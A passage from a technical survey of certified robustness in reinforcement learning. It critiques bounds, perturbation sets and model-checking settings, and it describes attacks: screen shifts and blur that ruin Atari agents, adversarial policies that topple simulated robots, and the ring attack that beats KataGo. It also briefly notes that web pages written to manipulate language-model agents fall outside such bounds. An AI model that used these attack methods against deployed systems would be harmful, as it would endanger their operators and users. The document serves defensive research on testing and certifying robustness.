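for any numbers $u$ and $v>0$. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to find the $u$ and $v$ that make this bound highest, then 10,000 new episodes to compute it with 99% confidence. The separate sample matters because a bound tuned and tested on the same episodes would look better than it is.

Different divergences suit different norms, so the method also covers $\ell_1$ budgets and limits on how many actions an adversary may change. In tests on CartPole and Freeway with $\ell_2$ budgets, it gave higher guarantees than the method of Kumar and colleagues, especially on Freeway with large budgets, but the advantage shrank as $\sigma$ increased. The guarantees stayed below the rewards under attack. Both methods gave much better guarantees than CROP's bound on the mean.

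Mu and colleagues' explanation for the improvement, that they use the full distribution of rewards instead of a set of thresholds, is doubtful. If the reward distribution were known exactly and Kumar and colleagues used every possible reward as a threshold, nobody could improve their bound without knowing more about the game, because a game whose reward falls steadily as the noise in one feature rises would meet the bound exactly. Any valid improvement must therefore come from the older method using too few thresholds or from the newer one handling sampling error better.

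### Guarantees for cautious decision-makers

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends *ReCePS* from average reward to the *exponential utility*

$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\theta J}\big],\qquad\theta<0.$$

Suppose one policy always earns 8, while another earns 10 in 90% of episodes and −10 in the rest. Both average 8, but with $\theta=-0.2$ the second has a utility of only 0.75. A more negative $\theta$ penalises bad episodes more heavily.

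The experiments used noise with $\sigma=0.05$ on Lunar Lander, 0.2 on CartPole and 0.5 on a machine replacement problem. The value of $\theta$ used in training could differ from the one used in the guarantee. On Lunar Lander, the guarantees improved as the training value went from −0.3 to −0.7, then got worse at −0.8.

The machine problem suggests why. Repairing a worn machine costs 2 before it fails and 5 afterwards. Risk-averse policies repair it at a lower level of wear, so a reading that is slightly too low is less likely to make them miss a necessary repair. Policies that are too risk-averse pay for unnecessary repairs.

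The results for large budgets on Lunar Lander deserve caution. The tests went up to nearly $\varepsilon=1$, or 20 times $\sigma$. Even 10,000 noisy episodes without a crash only show, with 99% confidence, that the crash probability is below about 0.0005. At $\varepsilon/\sigma=5$, the Gaussian bound raises that limit to 0.95. Beyond $\varepsilon=0.25$, a sound guarantee therefore cannot rule out that almost every episode ends in the worst possible way, and differences between training methods are weak evidence about robustness.

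### Perturbing only the first state

The derivation in the risk-sensitive paper assumes that the adversary perturbs only the initial state. Taken literally, this would make the guarantee almost useless, because an adversary could wait to attack until the lander is close to the ground. The paper argues that an early perturbation affects everything that follows, but a policy may easily recover from one false reading.

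Kumar and colleagues give a better justification by proving that spreading a fixed $\ell_2$ budget over an episode, even adaptively, cannot cause a larger divergence than using it all at the first step. The guarantee therefore also covers later attacks. The same holds for $\ell_1$ budgets, since a sequence's $\ell_2$ norm never exceeds its $\ell_1$ norm.

The guarantee does not hold for every norm the paper claims to cover, which is any $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p\ge1$. With one feature, 100 steps and a total $\ell_4$ budget of 0.5, an adversary who uses the whole budget at the first step causes an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.5. Spreading the budget evenly allows a perturbation of 0.158 at every step, for a total $\ell_2$ size of 1.58. A guarantee derived from the first-step attack would not cover this stronger attack. The experiments are unaffected because they use only $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$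 budgets.

### Sampling error and the original policy

The formulas need the true probability $p$ under noise, but a tester can only estimate it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 noisy episodes end in a collision. With 99% confidence, $p$ is at most 0.055, so at $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$ the upper limit under attack is 0.137, compared with 0.126 if $p$ were exactly 0.05. The increase is about 0.08, so the policy still satisfies $\alpha=0.1$. If the tester ran only 100 episodes and saw 5 collisions, $p$ could be as high as 0.126. The limit under attack would then be 0.26, and the increase of 0.13 would exceed $\alpha$.

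The 99% refers to chance in the tester's sampling. If many testers repeated the procedure, at most 1% of them would report a false limit. It does not mean that the guarantee fails against 1% of attacks. A tester who estimates several probabilities needs higher confidence in each one. For CartPole, Kumar and colleagues estimated 200 probabilities at 99.975% confidence each, so that all the estimates held together with 95% confidence. Sampling also takes time, and at their speeds 10,000 episodes of Freeway took almost four hours.

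These guarantees don't cover the original policy run without noise. Suppose a policy crashes a car only when its reading is between 5.30 and 5.31, and the true value is 5. With noise of $\sigma=1$, the probability of a crash is 0.004 with or without an attack that adds 0.305 to the reading. Without noise, the same attack causes a crash every time.

Adding noise can also make a policy collide more often even without an attack. Suppose the original policy collides in 1% of episodes and the noisy one in 5%. The upper limit of 0.126 is then 0.076 above the noisy policy's rate but 0.116 above the original's. The noisy policy meets $\alpha=0.1$ relative to its own collision rate, but an operator who switches to it for protection may see the collision rate rise by more than 0.1.

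## Failures outside the perturbation set

A driving policy may have a valid certificate against pixel changes of up to 1/255 and still crash after someone knocks the camera two degrees out of line. The crash doesn't contradict the certificate, because the tilted image is outside its perturbation set. A guarantee is false if a perturbation inside the set breaks the bound, perhaps because the verifier has a bug or because sampled neuron ranges missed a corner of the set. Correcting a false guarantee requires a better proof, but covering the tilted camera requires a larger perturbation set.

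Of the targets for attack that Wu and colleagues list, the guarantees described so far cover only observations.

### Where ε and the norm come from

In most of the tests above, $\varepsilon$ is chosen by convention. For Atari games, 1/255 is the smallest change an 8-bit pixel can show, and the usual justification is that people can't see it. For simulated robots, the values ran from 0.05 for Walker2d to 0.15 for Ant. A simulated robot has no physical sensor whose errors could determine $\varepsilon$, so these values mainly help researchers compare methods. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is convenient because it gives each feature its own range, which interval propagation needs as input.

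For a real sensor, $\varepsilon$ can be chosen from measured errors. Suppose a distance sensor has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 3 cm covers 99.7% of readings, but in an episode of 1,000 steps, the chance that at least one reading falls outside the set is 93%. Reducing that chance to about 1% requires an $\varepsilon$ of 4.4 cm.

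If this chance is $\eta$ and the policy is $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-robust, the sensor's noise changes $P(\varphi)$ by at most $\alpha+\eta$. A hypothetical second sensor that replaces every reading outside the set with the nearest allowed one makes only $\varepsilon$-bounded errors, so it changes $P(\varphi)$ by at most $\alpha$. Runs with the two sensors can differ only if some reading falls outside the set, which happens with probability $\eta$. At 3 cm, $\eta$ is so large that the bound is nearly useless, however small $\alpha$ is.

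### Shifts, rotations and brightness

Some researchers object that small $\ell_\infty$ changes are the wrong perturbation set. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies with simple changes to the screen that can be made without knowing the policy. She measured the share of the score that each change removed, where 100% means that the policy got only the game's minimum score.

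The table gives averages over ten runs of BankHeist. The agent with an action penalty uses the 2020 training method of Zhang and colleagues. RADIAL, another robust training method, uses interval propagation to bound the Q-values.

| Change to the screen | Ordinary agent | Action penalty | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 1.2, plus 40 | 97.1% | 88.1% | 95.9% |
| Compression artifacts | 98.4% | 96.0% | 100% |
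| Perspective (corners move by at most 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur over 5 × 5 pixels | 98.3% | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| Rotation by 1.4 degrees | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Shift by one pixel in each direction | 98.9% | 100% | 100% |

Robust training gave almost no protection outside the perturbation set, although one agent resisted blur. In the game JamesBond, a one-pixel shift reduced an ordinary agent's score by 86.5%, while a gradient-based attack that searches for the smallest harmful change reduced it by 45.1%.

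Korkmaz also measured how different the changed screens look, using a distance based on the internal activations of an image-recognition network. In Pong, the distance was 0.61 for the gradient-based attack and only 0.014 for the perspective change, yet both eliminated nearly all of the agent's score. In BankHeist, however, the distance was larger for blur (0.17) than for the gradient-based attack (0.07).

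She goes further and claims that ordinary agents are *more* robust than adversarially trained ones. The table doesn't support this, since all three agents collapse under most of the changes. Her evidence comes from varying the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness, for example, ruined the adversarially trained policy and barely affected the ordinary one.

None of these results contradicts a certificate. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as Korkmaz's settings suggest, adding 3.1 to every pixel is a perturbation of 3.1/255, about three times the radius at which Zhang and colleagues certified their agents. Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial training protects against fine-grained patterns but neglects broad changes such as brightness. This explanation is incomplete, because the ball also contains uniform brightness changes of up to 1/255, which training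 with bounds over the whole ball covers.

A larger $\varepsilon$ would cover the brightness change, but it would be a poor way to cover a shift. Suppose an object has brightness 200 and its background has brightness 50. Moving the object by one pixel changes the pixels at its edges by 150, so the ball needs a radius of 150/255. That ball also contains the image in which background replaces the whole object. No policy can respond properly to an object that its observation doesn't show, so it is unreasonable to require robustness over this ball.

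Korkmaz is therefore right that the $\ell_\infty$ norm is a bad measure of what people would notice. Her conclusion that work on certified training was "misdirected" is too strong, because the definition of robustness does not depend on that norm.

### Building the set from the sensor

The perturbation set $B(s)$ can contain any observations. An engineer who knows that a camera mount can slip by up to two pixels in each direction, and that the brightness can drift by up to 20 levels, can fill the set with exactly the images these changes produce. The 25 possible shifts and 41 whole-number brightness offsets give 1,025 images for each state. A program can run the policy on every one and collect the resulting actions in $\Omega(s)$. It cannot do this for a ball with $\varepsilon=1/255$, which contains far more images.

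The engineer can also combine the two by placing a small ball around each of the 1,025 images and bounding the network over each ball. For low-dimensional sensors, the specification may give a separate error range for every feature. Hopper's torso angle and angular velocity, for example, can have different limits because the policy tolerates very different errors in them.

A perturbation set can include only disturbances that someone has thought of. A set of shifts and brightness changes, for example, leaves out rotation, a cracked lens and a sticker on a road sign. Testing a policy with Korkmaz's six changes doesn't fill this gap, because each is a single attack at a single strength.

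### Opponents who act within the environment

An attacker often can't alter observations directly. A pedestrian, for example, can step into the road but can't edit the pixels in a car's camera. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) introduced a threat model for this case, in which the attacker controls another agent in the same environment and the victim's observations stay accurate.

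The victims were simulated robots that had learned two-player games by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, as it does with false observations, but its actions are now the other player's moves. Training an adversary in this MDP with PPO took less than 3% as many steps as training the victims.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner lost its balance. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%, so an unfamiliar opponent alone was not enough to make the runner lose.

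Gleave and colleagues then showed that the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it. When they replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary. The change made it do worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games.

The $\varepsilon$-ball gives no protection here, even though the runner's observations are unperturbed. A certificate for a state in which the blocker stands upright covers only observations within $\varepsilon$ of that state. When the blocker lies on the floor, many of its joint positions differ by far more than 0.05, so the new observation is outside the ball. A certificate computed at the new state would show only that small observation errors don't change the runner's action, which is already bad.

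A bound on $P(\varphi)$ doesn't carry over either when an adversary replaces the normal blocker, because the blocker's behaviour is part of the transition function $T$. In a small game, a tester can give the model checker the opponent's legal moves as choices, just as with the adversary's false readings. The result is a worst case over all opponents. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, which is too many for this method.

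### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots might have been so easy to beat because they were not especially skilled. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it could query KataGo's network during training.

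The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After a fixed rule blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo normally looks ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in *visits*. At 4,096 visits, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 95.7% of games. At ten million visits, it still won 72%.

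The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. It exploits one specific weakness, which human experts have learned to exploit without a computer's help.

An $\ell_\infty$ certificate would be misleading for Go. If the network reads the board as zeros and ones, a ball with $\varepsilon=0.5$ contains no board except the true one, so every Go program, however weak, would get a perfect certificate. Limiting the number of changed stones instead would penalize good play. Moving one stone can determine whether a whole group survives, so a good player *should* respond differently after the change.

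Text perturbations are also hard to bound for agents built on language models. Words are discrete, and deleting "not" can reverse an instruction. A tester could allow only listed synonyms, but with five for each word, a 20-word instruction has about $3.7\times10^{15}$ versions. This set would also exclude attacks in which someone writes a whole web page for the agent to read.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues acknowledge that robustness has no obvious definition in Go. They propose that a robust program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, that training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of computation, and that more search should let it overcome its weaknesses. They tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developer, who had added hand-written examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second,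 Tseng and colleagues retrained the program and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network was the cause of the weakness.

| Defence | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
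| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. More search cut one adversary's win rate against the retrained program from 81% to 4%, though the adversary from the last round still won 42% of games when the program searched far more. In each round, the program learned to beat the adversary it trained against more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but then lost to new versions of the ring attack that look nearly the same to a human. Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

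### Changing the state or the action

An attacker may also tamper with the environment before the policy starts. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studied this in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two characters make and serve soup. The attacker may leave onions or dishes on empty counters or put onions in an empty pot. The policy observes these changes correctly, yet they significantly reduced the rewards of widely used agents.

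They measure distance by the number of objects the attacker places rather than by a norm, and they require that the altered kitchen be reachable from the normal starting position. Sets like this can be small. With ten empty counters, each of which can take an onion or a dish, an attacker who places at most two objects can produce 201 starting states, including the original. A tester with a model of the game could check the property from each of them.

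Errors can also enter between the policy and the motors. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, consider an adversary who adds a change $\Delta$ to the action, with $\|\Delta\|_\infty\le e$. They compute the worst case for a fixed policy by repeatedly applying

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow rew(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le e}\ \mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\,Q(s',\,a'+\Delta)\Big].$$

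This calculation is the same as the one for false observations, except that the adversary has a different set of choices. The minimum is outside the average over $a'$, so the adversary picks $\Delta$ without knowing which action a random policy has drawn. An adversary that could see the action first might do more damage.

A guarantee about observations doesn't cover errors in executing actions. In the corridor, false readings don't affect the policy that always goes right, but if a fault can reverse the motor at both positions, the policy's probability of reaching the hazard rises from 0.011 to 0.890.

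A guarantee about actions can, however, imply one about observations. Suppose bounds on the network show that changing an observation by at most $\varepsilon$ changes a deterministic policy's action by at most $e$. The action adversary could then directly make any change in action that the observation adversary can cause, so a guarantee against action errors of up to $e$ also covers observation errors of up to $\varepsilon$.

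### Errors in the environment model

A model checker computes $P^{max}(\varphi)$ for one transition function. The result is correct for that model, but a real robot may slip more often than the transition function specifies. With exact probabilities, the set of environments contains only the modeled one, and the real environment may differ from it.

*Interval models* enlarge this set by replacing each probability with a range. In each state, the model checker may use any probabilities that stay within their ranges and add up to 1. In their orchard game, Volk and colleagues replaced the 1/6 probability of each die face with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The players' best chance of winning, originally 0.631, fell to 0.432 with the least favorable probabilities and rose to 0.796 with the most favorable ones.

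The same method can combine model error with false readings. Take the original corridor policy at $\varepsilon=1$, and suppose engineers know only that the robot slips with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the slip probabilities at positions 1 and 2. As before, the adversary reports 3 at position 2 to send the robot left. The worst case is

$$P^{max}(F\,hazard)=\frac{(1-q_2)\,q_1}{(1-q_2)\,q_1+q_2}.$$

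| What engineers know about slipping | $P^{max}$ | Increase over the undisturbed robot | Passes at $\alpha=0.5$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability is exactly 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.463 | yes |
| Between 0.05 and 0.15, equal at both positions | 0.487 | 0.485 | yes |
| Between 0.05 and 0.15, may differ | 0.740 | 0.732 | no |

An interval model gives the last row because it allows the probabilities to vary independently in each state. If the robot's wheels are equally slippery everywhere, the result is sound but pessimistic. The orchard figures are also pessimistic, since a real die's weighting doesn't change as the trees empty.

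The wrong setting in Storm can make this check give a false guarantee. Storm's "robust" mode sets the uncertain probabilities to the worst values for whoever makes the choices in the model, and its "cooperative" mode sets them to the best. In the orchard, the players make the choices, so "robust" gives the cautious answer. In a robustness check, the *adversary* makes them, so the tester needs "cooperative" mode. Computing $P^{max}$ in "robust" mode would give the slips the worst probabilities for the adversary and return 0.221 instead of 0.740.

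The ranges usually come from data. If a robot slips in 10 of 100 test moves, a 95% confidence interval for the slip probability runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. With 100 slips in 1,000 moves, it narrows to about 0.08 to 0.12. The true probability may still lie outside the interval, and then the computed bound may be false for the real robot. Widening the intervals also won't add an outcome that the engineers left out of the model, such as a wheel falling off.

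### Errors that change slowly

Sometimes the perturbation set is too large. A GPS receiver that drifts two metres to the left will probably still be off to the left a moment later, but an ordinary $\varepsilon$-bounded adversary may report two metres left at one step and two metres right at the next. Xu and colleagues therefore study *time-coupled* perturbations, which stay in the ball and also obey a limit on how fast they change. If $p_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, they require

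$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le m_t,\qquad m_t=m_{t-1}+c\,\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Every such sequence is also $\varepsilon$-bounded, so a guarantee over the whole ball remains valid. It may be pessimistic, because the most damaging attack may need jumps that the limit forbids.

Under this definition, the limit never shrinks, so the restriction can eventually lose its effect. Take one feature with $\varepsilon=0.5$, $c=0.1$ and a starting limit of 0.1. An adversary who holds the perturbation at 0.5 raises the limit by 0.05 per step. After 18 steps the limit is 1.0, enough to jump from one end of the range to the other. Xu and colleagues' estimate of the worst-case safety cost also takes the maximum over every action the ball allows, regardless of the previous perturbation.

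With a fixed limit, a model checker can use the narrower set by storing the previous error in the state. For an integer reading that may be off by up to 2, this multiplies the number of states by at most five. If the error may change by only 1 per step, the adversary has at most three readings to choose from instead of five.

The extra work does not always help. In the corridor at $\varepsilon=1$, an adversary who adds 1 to every reading already raises the probability of reaching the hazard to the full 0.474.
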